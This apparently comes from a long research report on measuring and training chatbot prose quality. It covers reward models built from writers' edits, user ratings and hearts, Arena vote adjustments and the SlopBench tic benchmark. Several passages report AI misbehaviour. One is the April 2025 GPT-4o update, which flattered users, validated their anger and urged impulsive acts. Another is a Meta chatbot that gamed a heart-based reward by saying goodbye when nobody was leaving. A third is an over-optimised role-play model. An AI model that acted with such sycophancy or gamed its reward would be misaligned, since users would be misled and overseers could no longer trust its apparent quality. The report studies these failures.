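By April 2025 the collection had grown to 1,282 pairs. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on 1,000 of them, along with the writers' scores out of ten for each paragraph before and after editing. In a test on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, the model chose the preferred text 74.3% of the time, averaged across the datasets. OpenAI's o3 did so 64.3% of the time and GPT-4o 40.9%, which is worse than guessing.

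The table compares the reward model with Pangram, a commercial tool for detecting AI text.

| What the dataset compares | Source of the preference | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning authors and AI imitations | Assumed: the author is better | 99.8% | 100% |
| Short stories, mostly AI against AI | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI paragraphs, with and without edits | Professional writers | 72.6% | 56.5% |
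| Award-winning authors and student imitations | Assumed: the author is better | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| AI responses on LM Arena | Public votes | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The near-perfect first result is weak evidence of taste, because the detector does just as well by recognising which text came from a machine. The third row is better evidence, because most of its comparisons are between two AI texts and the detector does only a little better than chance. The reward model agrees with professional writers on 72.6% of those comparisons. On LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous responses and vote, the reward model does no better than chance. None of the other models tested reached 60% there, so those votes are hard to predict from the text alone.

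Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose between edits. They had models write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, generated 20 edited versions of each, and picked the version with the highest score. Nine professional writers ranked the chosen version, the draft and a randomly selected edit. The chosen version had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The reward model's scores matched the writers' rankings in 66% of the comparisons, and in 72.2% of those where the scores were more than one point apart.

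In one example, a narrator remembers showing a first novel to their father. The draft, which has an embrace "that spoke volumes" and a belief that "remains a compass", scores 3.30. The chosen edit drops both phrases, ends with "I swear I can still hear him now", and scores 6.84. The new ending is plainer, but it is also a familiar way to end a piece about a dead parent, and could become a tic if the reward always favoured it.

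The reward is also less precise about single faults than about whole paragraphs. Each additional correction by a writer raised the median score by 0.2. When two paragraphs scored within half a point of each other, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. So when one tic is removed from a paragraph, the score predicts which version a given writer would prefer barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning can still turn a preference that slight into a large change in how a model writes, as the earlier example of a small bonus showed.

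Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test that. Picking the best of 20 edits gives a model little chance to exploit a flawed reward, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly reinforces whatever raises the score. Other researchers have trained models on rewards for writing. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports better stories after training with a reward model that matched human judgements of creativity 68% of the time. *Writing-Zero* (2025) also reports improvements, but crosses out some of its scores because the model may have exploited the reward.

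The writers' reward does not transfer well to other kinds of text. When Shaib and colleagues applied it to their own material, its correlation with the editors' slop verdicts was 0.25 for news and 0.15 for short answers. Its correlation with the number of highlighted passages in news was higher, at 0.48. This is another reason to train on marked passages rather than overall verdicts.

### Experts and other readers on the same prose

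The writers who made these edits are a narrow group. All 18 in the original collection were between 26 and 35 and had studied creative writing at graduate level. Five of them edited 57% of the paragraphs. A developer who trains a chatbot on their corrections assumes that other people want the same kind of prose these writers do.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers with graduate training to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 such writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, but the general readers rated the AI excerpt as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending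 on the model.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports majority votes from a comparison with the same design. Experts chose the human text for quality 82.7% of the time, while lay readers chose it 44% of the time. A reward based on either group's choices would push a model toward writing that the other group dislikes.

The general readers' choices would also make a weak training signal, because the readers hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. The trained writers' judgements are easier to learn, but some of their agreement may come from similar training, just as Wikipedia editors who use the same guide tend to notice the same things. The general readers' low agreement suggests there may be no single public taste to compare with that of the trained writers.

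*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two main types of reader among people who read AI and human stories. One type, mostly lay readers, valued readable text with a rich vocabulary. A developer could train on each group's preferences separately instead of averaging them.

In one experiment, removing what experts dislike did not put off general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors and repeated the comparison. Both groups now preferred the AI excerpts for quality, the trained writers in 58% of comparisons and the general readers in 70%. The new AI text had fewer clichés, which the researchers see as one reason the trained writers changed their minds. But training on an author's complete works changes much more than the number of clichés. Before that training, measurable features of style, chiefly clichés, explained only about 16%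 of the trained writers' aversion to text that a detector could identify as AI. The experiment therefore can't show that general readers would welcome a model with only its clichés removed.

Experts are most useful for faults that other people can check. If a copy-editor highlights a quotation attributed to the wrong scientist, or a paragraph that repeats the one before it, a reader can see the problem without sharing the editor's taste. Whether a description is too ornate is more a matter of preference. An expert can still identify the ornate passages, but the developer has to ask the model's users how much those passages bother them.

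Professional readers' answers may also differ from their choices. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts written by people with versions revised by a language model. They tended to prefer the revised versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but a subgroup who gave their opinions of AI writing were mostly negative about it. Readers disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy or authentic, with some strongly preferring the revised text and others the original.

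## What users' ratings and votes reward

Professional corrections cost about $4 a paragraph and come from a small group with similar training. A chatbot's ordinary users react to its responses all day, at almost no cost to the developer. They click thumbs up or down, choose between two responses, rephrase requests, tell the chatbot what it got wrong, and keep chatting or leave. Each reaction is to a particular response, so the developer has the passage and the request that prompted it, which forum complaints often lack.

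### What each signal leaves out

| Signal | What the developer learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a response pleased someone who chose to click | The reason, and the opinion of everyone who didn't click |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two responses someone preferred | Which difference decided it, and whether both were bad |
| Rephrased request | That the first response probably missed | Whether the response or the request was at fault |
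| Explicit correction | What this user wants changed | Whether other users want the same change |
| Continued use | That the user wrote again or came back | Whether the cause was satisfaction, habit or an unanswered question |

Users react to a chatbot's messages in writing much more often than they click to rate them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025), a model sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of messages the user tried again with new details or feedback, in 5% repeated the request unchanged, and in 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The 27% includes requests such as "Could you provide more details?", so it isn't a rate of complaint.

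A thumbs-down rarely comes with a reason. If a response opens with flattery, gets a date wrong and ends in eight bullet points, the user could be objecting to any of these faults. A reward model can learn to separate them only if it is trained on many ratings of responses that have some of the faults and not others.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much it matters when feedback leaves out the reason. They planted errors in good responses to mathematics, programming and logic questions, then asked two models to improve the responses with different amounts of feedback.

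| Feedback given | Errors fixed by the smaller model | Errors fixed by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 86% |
| Something is wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What is wrong | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

Saying only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down does, gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. It would probably help less with style, because a model can't find the phrase that irritated someone the way it can find a mistake in a calculation, by rechecking it.

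### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of good ratings preceding a bad release. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

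A modest change in the weights of two rewards can reverse an incentive. In an invented example, a flattering response loses 0.3 points under the primary reward and gains 1 point under the thumbs reward. If the primary reward makes up 90% of the total and thumbs 10%, flattery loses 0.27 points and gains 0.1, a net loss of 0.17. If the split is 70% to 30%, flattery loses 0.21 and gains 0.3, a net gain of 0.09. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, training would cut the odds of flattery to less than a fifth in the first case and multiply them by about 2.5 in the second.

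The new model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but a few said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, so it had to weigh these vague concerns against the favourable results, and it released the model based on the results.

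The release began on Thursday, 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

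OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change may have contributed. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. So the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs reward caused the problem, or would have caused it alone.

The model had done well in A/B tests, but many people publicly condemned it within days. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this explanation, the same person can enjoy compliments at first and tire of them a few days later. The approval and the complaints may also have come from different people, since an average rating can improve while a minority becomes furious, and furious users are more likely to post. OpenAI did not say what share of users disliked the model, so we can't tell from its account which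 explanation matters more. In either case, the A/B test measured approval but did not detect the fault. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good.

Other evidence makes the thumbs reward a plausible contributor. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring responses. This happens even if raters don't prefer flattery in general, as long as the responses they like best contain more of it than the rest.

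### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to earn more positive reactions from users. They collected a million responses from Meta's chatbot, 100,000 of which users had marked with a heart, and trained a reward model to predict which ones had a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

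| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The test doesn't directly measure what users thought of the messages they didn't heart. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many.

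After training on those hearts, the chatbot was more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and scored lower on helpfulness. It also said goodbye more often, sometimes when nobody was leaving. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the reward model learned the association. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye after each message. The two versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Average length barely changed, so a check for longer responses would have missed these changes.

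A reward for continued use might encourage the opposite habit, since ending a response with a question invites another message. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team at Meta used such signals to develop the company's role-playing characters. The team tried to predict five reactions, including whether the user would write again within ten minutes. The signals remained noisy after extensive filtering, so the team relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward. It used only two of the predictions, for continuing and for a thumbs-up, and only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

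Nie and colleagues released eight versions to the public, and seven increased engagement. The exception, the twelfth version overall, shows over-optimisation in a real product. Their reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from public users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, the number of people chatting hardly changed, and those who chatted were 2.9% less engaged. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

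The developers also look for tics directly. Annotators say whether a response follows a template that recurs across responses or conversations, which partly makes up for the fact that ordinary raters can't see repetition. The developers also count features such as emoji and the phrase "I feel like..." in preferred and rejected responses. If a phrase is much more common in the preferred ones, they can intervene before training amplifies it.

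### Training on what users write back

A written correction can give the reason for a user's dissatisfaction, which a click leaves out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether this makes corrections better training material. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had expressed dissatisfaction and had GPT-4o mini write one set of new responses using the user's feedback and another using only the original request. They then trained small models to imitate one set or the other.

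The results depended on the test. With the WildChat conversations, the model Vicuna scored 6.86 on a set of 80 short questions after training on the responses that used feedback, and 6.38 after training on the fresh ones. On longer, more complex requests, it scored 23.4 with feedback and 28.0 without. A second model, Mistral, scored 31.8 on those requests with feedback and 51.7 without. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex requests were already clear, and that learning to guess at unstated wishes made the models follow those requests less closely.

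They also tried using only whether feedback was positive or negative, which is close to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were mixed, and Vicuna got slightly worse on the complex requests. Praise was particularly unreliable. In some conversations, users thanked the model for breaking its safety rules.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback was useful but that automatic evaluation had hidden its value. In 1,000 real conversations, their larger model resolved the user's issue 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. When only the revision based on feedback had succeeded, a strong AI judge comparing the two revisions picked the successful one just 34% of the time. With planted errors, where the researchers knew the right answer, the judge picked the successful revision only 55% of the time. Revisions made without feedback had more style changes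 and fewer content corrections, and the judge often favoured them.

The second figure is more reliable than the first, because the automatic check of whether a revision had succeeded agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24), compared with 0.81 on planted errors. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to score their tests, so some of the damage they measured may reflect that model's biases. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they can't show how much of it does.

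Jin and colleagues got better results from WildChat after filtering it heavily. They had a small Llama model rewrite the dataset's unsatisfactory responses using the user's next message, then trained the model to prefer the rewrites. The model also received a summary of the user's tastes, based on their earlier conversations. In the test, the model wrote this summary itself. An AI judge, asked to simulate the user, compared the model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 54.9% afterwards.

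Most of that gain did not depend on the users' corrections. A version trained on fresh rewrites, made without the feedback, reached 47.3%, a gain of about 15 points, and the corrections added about 8 more. Ten human participants also preferred the trained model to the original Llama 73% of the time, but they did not compare it with the version trained on fresh rewrites.

Without filtering, the improvement over the original model was only 2.5 points. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original response, which removed harmful or confused feedback. The same filter could discard valid complaints about style. If the reward model gives higher scores to bullet points and a user asks for plain paragraphs, the rewrite may score lower and be discarded. Jin and colleagues gave the reward model a summary of the user's tastes, which reduces this risk if the summary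 mentions the preference.

### The case for ratings

Despite these failures, developers have good reasons to keep collecting ratings. Users bring their own tasks and know what they wanted, while an annotator has to guess. Jin and colleagues found that requests in WildChat were more varied than those in two widely used sets of annotated preferences. A large product can also collect enough ratings even if users rarely give them. If 0.1% of messages received a heart, a product that sends 100 million messages would collect 100,000 hearts, the number Han and colleagues used.

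Ratings can also predict how users will react to a new model. Across ten earlier models that Han and colleagues had not trained on hearts, the average predicted heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the heart rate after release. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was also associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But people who like a product may both leave more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

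Ratings are less useful for settling questions users disagree on. Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations.

| Preference | Share of users | Opposite preference | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansive responses | 49.9% | Concise responses | 36.0% |
| Expert-level responses | 59.8% | Responses suited to beginners | 24.1% |
| Serious, formal tone | 84.5% | Casual, humorous tone | 4.9% |
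| Structured responses | 77.1% | Free-form, conversational responses | 9.1% |

A single default length, whether short or long, would disappoint a large group of users. The figures for tone also conflict with the evidence from Meta, where a bubbly style earned hearts. The two products may have different users, and people often leave hearts in emotional conversations. The WildChat figures may also reflect users' tasks rather than their preferences. Someone who asks for a formal letter to a landlord doesn't necessarily want the chatbot to be formal in conversation.

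### How much do voters disagree?

LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, combines votes from thousands of people into one ranking of models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examines how well that ranking reflects individual voters. It ranks the models separately for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in a public set of the site's data, then compares each ranking with the overall one.

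The average correlation was 0.04, close to zero, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and 0.43 using Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts a model's score a little after each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what most individuals prefer, and suggest that Elo hides some of the differences between individuals by smoothing the scores.

Few votes per person could explain much of the gap. The 115 people averaged 59 queries each, spread over 20 models, so a typical model appeared only about six times in one person's votes. Imagine that everyone had identical tastes, and that the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. A model one standard deviation stronger than another would win 64% of the time. With six appearances per model, chance would add an error of roughly 150 points to each person's estimate. The expected correlation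 with the true strengths would then be about

100 / √(100² + 150²) ≈ 0.55

For someone with only 25 votes, the figure would be about 0.4. These are rough estimates, but chance alone could produce the observed Elo figure of 0.43.

The Bradley-Terry figure is too low for this explanation alone to account for it. Voters must still share some preferences, because both methods used the same votes and the Elo correlation would be very hard to explain otherwise. A more likely cause is the way Bradley-Terry handles sparse data. If a voter compares a model only twice and it wins both times, its best-fitting strength is infinite, so two lucky wins can put it at the top of that voter's ranking.

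Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted individual rankings from the topics people asked about and how they wrote. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they tested the predictions on only 18 people and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models, which makes the results look better than they would on new voters. A more direct test would split each person's votes in half and check whether one half predicted the other better than other people's votes did.

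### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Even when voters agree, they may be rewarding presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted the site's ranking for this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula. In a simplified version with length alone, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + c × z)

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two models, and z is the difference in length between their responses divided by the total length. Responses of 20 and 40 words give a z of 0.33, while responses of 500 and 520 words give 0.02. The regression estimates c together with the strengths, and can separate them because each model's responses vary in length. If models win more often when they write more, c is positive.

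Suppose model A wins 70% of its votes against model B and its responses are three times as long, so z is 0.5. A 70% win rate corresponds to a value of 0.85 inside the sigmoid, and if c is 1, length accounts for 0.5 of that. If the responses were equally long, A's expected win rate would be about 59%.

Li and colleagues adjusted for headings, bold text and lists as well as length, and found that length mattered most by far. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but tone had only a small effect once the regression accounted for length and formatting. Even the gap between very positive and neutral responses was then only about a quarter as large as the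 coefficient for length. More emoji did not help.

Companies have an incentive to exploit such preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the site's ranking that differed from its public release. The site said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone.

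Private testing can inflate scores without any change in style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the site for letting some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they chose. Willison quotes its finding that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and chance typically shifted each score by 10 points, the best one would score about 20 points too high.

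Adjusting for style is now common. Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena that collects votes during ordinary chats and adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

The adjusted ranking is an imperfect measure of substance. A response that explains its reasoning step by step is often both longer and better, so the regression may attribute some of the explanation's benefit to length. Voters may also simply like longer responses, in which case the adjustment removes a real preference. AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares models' responses to 805 instructions, initially had no correction for length because people showed a similar bias toward longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) explains that the developers added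 one after the test became a public leaderboard.

These adjustments also leave the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will still learn to favour length unless the training includes a similar correction.

The same regression could show whether voters reward a tic. A developer would add a feature for "it's not X, it's Y" and check whether its coefficient was positive, with length and formatting held constant. If the phrase appears in 2% of responses, only about 4% of comparisons have it on exactly one side. Detecting a 55% preference would take at least 400 such comparisons, or about 10,000 votes in total, which a large arena can supply. A positive coefficient would show only that voters like the phrase within a single comparison, and they could still tire of it over a week. The developer would also need to identify the phrase correctly in thousands of responses, which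 Boggia's simple detector could not do reliably.

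## Counting overused words and sentence patterns

A program can count how often a phrase appears in thousands of responses without asking anyone to vote, and can find repetition that someone comparing two responses would never see. But the count means little until a researcher compares it with how often people write the phrase, and the result can depend as much on which human texts the researcher chooses as on the model.

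### From a count to a ratio

The researcher measures how often a pattern occurs per 1,000 words in the model's responses and in a reference corpus, a large collection of human writing. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate shows how heavily the model overuses the pattern. If a model writes "delve" 12 times in 60,000 words and people write it 3 times in 150,000, the rates are 0.2 and 0.02, so the model uses the word ten times as often. "The" is far more frequent in both, but its ratio is close to 1. *Antislop* (2025) also distinguishes patterns that are common in all writing from patterns that stand out as a model's own. It adds that the overused patterns in fiction differ from those in professional writing.

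The choice of corpus can greatly change the ratio. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics, and GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate was therefore about three times the human average, 32 times the lowest human rate, and less than two-thirds of the highest. The ratio would be about 400 if the same GPT-4.1 essays were compared with a corpus of old blog posts that had 0.026 dashes per 1,000 words.

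Keyboards may partly explain that last figure. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that most keyboards have no em dash key, so writers need a shortcut, a menu or an autocorrect rule. If people typed one or two hyphens instead, a program counting em dashes would miss them.

A newer corpus has the opposite problem, because it contains AI text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI detector on 490,000 English web pages. By July 2026, more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing. Among such pages, em dashes rose from 0.58 per 1,000 words in early 2023 to 1.12 in 2026, and "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though it remained rare. A model that consistently used five em dashes per 1,000 words would therefore have gone from 8.6 times the web's rate to 4.5 times.

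Model-written text in the reference corpus can hide much of a model's overuse of a phrase. Suppose people use a phrase 0.5 times per 1,000 words and a model uses it 5 times, a true ratio of 10. If the model wrote a third of the reference corpus and people wrote the rest, the corpus rate would be 2 per 1,000 words, and the measured ratio would fall to 2.5.

Response length also affects these counts. Some researchers count the share of responses that contain a tic at least once, which penalises long responses. If a tic occurs at random twice per 1,000 words, it will appear in about 18% of 100-word responses and 70% of 600-word ones. Counting per 1,000 words avoids this but is misleading for openings such as "Great question!", which can occur only once per response. A model that doubled the length of its responses would halve its rate per 1,000 words, although users would see the phrase in just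 as many responses.

### Four measures in SlopBench

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) used counts like these to compare 18 models from 11 developers. The researchers wrote 112 tasks, such as declining a discount, explaining a delay to a manager or writing a cover letter, which called for 30 emails, 28 social media posts, 27 essays and 27 workplace chat messages. They planned to run each task ten times per model and obtained 19,928 of the 20,160 planned responses. They scored four habits from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and chose the weights themselves.

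| Measure | What raises the score | Compared with | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Exceeding the word limit | The limit set for the task | 35% |
| Repeated openers | Starting several responses with the same five words | The model's other responses to the task | 30% |
| Paragraph rhythm | Paragraphs of similar length | Human writing of the same kind | 20% |
| Stock phrases and patterns | Using listed expressions more often than people do | Human writing of the same kind | 15% |

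The human writing all predates ChatGPT. It consists of emails from the energy company Enron, blog posts, tweets and messages from the chat service Discord.

The score for repeated openers is based on

(p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of responses to a task and p is the share that begin with the most common opening. If six of ten responses begin "Thanks for sending this over", p is 0.6. Even ten different openings would give a p of 0.1, so the formula subtracts that minimum and rescales the rest: (0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.56, or 56 out of 100. Ten different openings score 0 and ten identical ones score 100. Roongta and colleagues average p across tasks before making this correction, which gives almost exactly the same scores.

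Mistral Large scored 91.2, so about 92% of its responses to a typical task started with the same five words. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest, at 24.8. The models differed far more on this measure than on the others, where the highest and lowest scores were about 17 points apart.

A repeated opening isn't always a fault. In most of the email tasks, a model's most common opening was a greeting to the person named in the prompt, which is normal in an email. When the researchers removed greetings and headings, the scores fell by 1.2 to 8.7 points but their order barely changed. The measure would also be easy to game in training. It treats "Thank you for sending this" as a different opening from "Thanks for sending this over", so a model that rotated ten versions of the same greeting would score 0.

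The length score can depend on a handful of responses. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score, 19.2, although its median response was 28% below the word limit. Three of its 1,120 responses ran to more than 2,000 words when the requested length was 25 to 70. If the researchers had capped the penalty for each response before averaging, the score would have been 8.3.

### How far the ranking holds up

Kimi K2.6 had the best overall score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the worst, 40.6. Roongta and colleagues tested how much the ranking depended on the weights in the score by recalculating it with 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large came last in 97% of them and Kimi K2.6 came first in 58%, but no set preserved the full order. When they repeatedly resampled the tasks, only Mistral Large kept the same rank. DeepSeek V4 Pro could plausibly rank anywhere from eighth worst to best.

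A model's rank also depends on the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best scores for email and workplace chat but the second worst for social media posts. A company choosing a model to draft emails would learn little from an average across the four kinds of writing.

The researchers then compared SlopBench's scores with human votes. Visitors to a companion website saw two responses to the same task, without the models' names, and chose the sloppier one or marked both. The site turned these votes into Elo ratings, in which a higher number means cleaner writing. If SlopBench's scores matched visitors' judgments, the correlation between the scores and the ratings would be strongly negative. The correlation was −0.115, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.37, so the votes are compatible with moderate agreement, no relationship or moderate disagreement.

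Roongta and colleagues simulated the ratings that would result if all 18 models were equally sloppy, using random votes with the same number of comparisons and share of ties as on the site. In the simulations, 90% of ratings fell between 1424 and 1577, as did 15 of the 18 real ratings. The gap between the highest and lowest real ratings was 209 points, and about 13% of simulations produced a larger one. The votes therefore don't show convincingly that visitors saw any difference between the models.

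Collecting more votes in the same way would not help. The site's version of Elo shifts a rating by 16 points whenever one of two equally rated models wins, no matter how many votes came before, so the ratings keep fluctuating. Even with 30 times as many simulated votes, the typical gap stayed at around 170 points. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once would fix this, and about 4,500 evenly distributed comparisons would then reduce the typical error in a model's rating to 16 points. Estimating the correlation to within roughly 0.3 either way would still require more models, about 46.

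The AI detector Pangram also couldn't show which texts read worse. The researchers gave it 18 texts from six of the models, and it correctly labelled every one 100% AI-generated, so the scores didn't distinguish between them.

All three researchers are affiliated with Slashy, a company that sells an AI email program and chooses models from other developers to run it. They disclose this conflict of interest and have published the prompts, responses and code, so anyone can recalculate the scores. But they did not register their plan in advance, and no one can tell from the public records whether they fixed the weights before seeing the results. Slashy's website ranks the models by a different formula that gives 40% of the weight to visitors' votes, and the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.21.

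A developer can still use the separate measures. Someone who learns that nine in ten replies start the same way knows one thing to change, but couldn't tell that from an overall score of 40.6.

### The Verbal Tic Index

An earlier attempt at a single score reported much closer agreement with readers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, describe a test of eight models on 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese, which produced 160,000 responses. Their Verbal Tic Index is

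0.3 × tic rate + 0.3 × sycophancy + 0.2 × lack of word variety + 0.2 × repetition

The tic rate is the share of responses with at least one tic, and the sycophancy score counts flattering openings and formulaic empathy. An opening like "That's a great question!" can therefore raise both. The researchers say they chose the weights to match human judgements of 500 responses as closely as possible.

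Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest index, 0.590, and DeepSeek V3.2 the lowest, 0.295. Tics were common in emotional support (a rate of 0.55) and rare in translation (0.09), and on average they more than doubled over a 20-turn conversation. The paper's 120 human raters found the more sycophantic models less natural, but the correlation of −0.87 is based on only eight models.

These results may not be reliable. Wu and colleagues say they collected all the responses between 1 and 15 March 2026 from models available at the time, but one of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, wasn't released until 16 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Early access could explain this, but the paper doesn't mention any. The paper also says that Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest sycophancy score, 0.312, while its table lists 0.298 for DeepSeek V3.2. The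 researchers did not publish the responses, so outsiders can't check the counts. The work has also appeared under another title, which describes it as a critical review of releases, research and public discussion. Until someone repeats the test, its scores are a poor basis for choosing a model or setting a training target.

### When famous words stop standing out

Both indexes include lists of suspicious expressions, but some of the best-known entries no longer distinguish models from people. In SlopBench, the median model used "delve", "tapestry" and "as an AI" no more often than people did in any of the four corpora. It used "not X but Y" more often than people did in essays, but not in emails, chat or social media posts. Complaints about the pattern may still be right, because a simple search also counts ordinary contrasts in human writing, as it did in Boggia's Italian test, and a median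 can hide one model that uses the pattern constantly.

Other expressions stood out more. The median model used "reach out" at least three times as often as people did in emails, essays and social media posts, and "circle back" at least three times as often in emails.

The models still used em dashes far more often than people did. They averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 per 1,000 words, while the human rates ranged from zero in emails and tweets to 0.041 on Discord. The lowest rate for any model in any kind of writing was twelve times the highest human rate. The age of the human corpora probably exaggerates the gap, since the tweets date from a time of strict character limits and the emails are older still. However, the Discord messages are from 2019 and 2020, when people could type em dashes easily enough but rarely did. Not all models overuse em dashes, and Meta's Llama models produced none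 in Freeburg's test.

A word's frequency in scientific papers can rise and fall within a few years. Juzek and Ward, in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that probably became more common in abstracts because scientists were using language models. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 such terms in the full text of articles. The share of articles containing "delve" rose from 0.5% before ChatGPT to 4.9% in 2024, then fell to 2.1% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, 30 of the 80 terms became less common, but the share of articles containing "leverage" rose from 7.0% to 10.3%.

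*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, where words known as signs of AI writing spiked around 2024 and then faded. The papers had started to become harder to read before chatbots were available, so the long record also helps separate the effect of AI from older trends.

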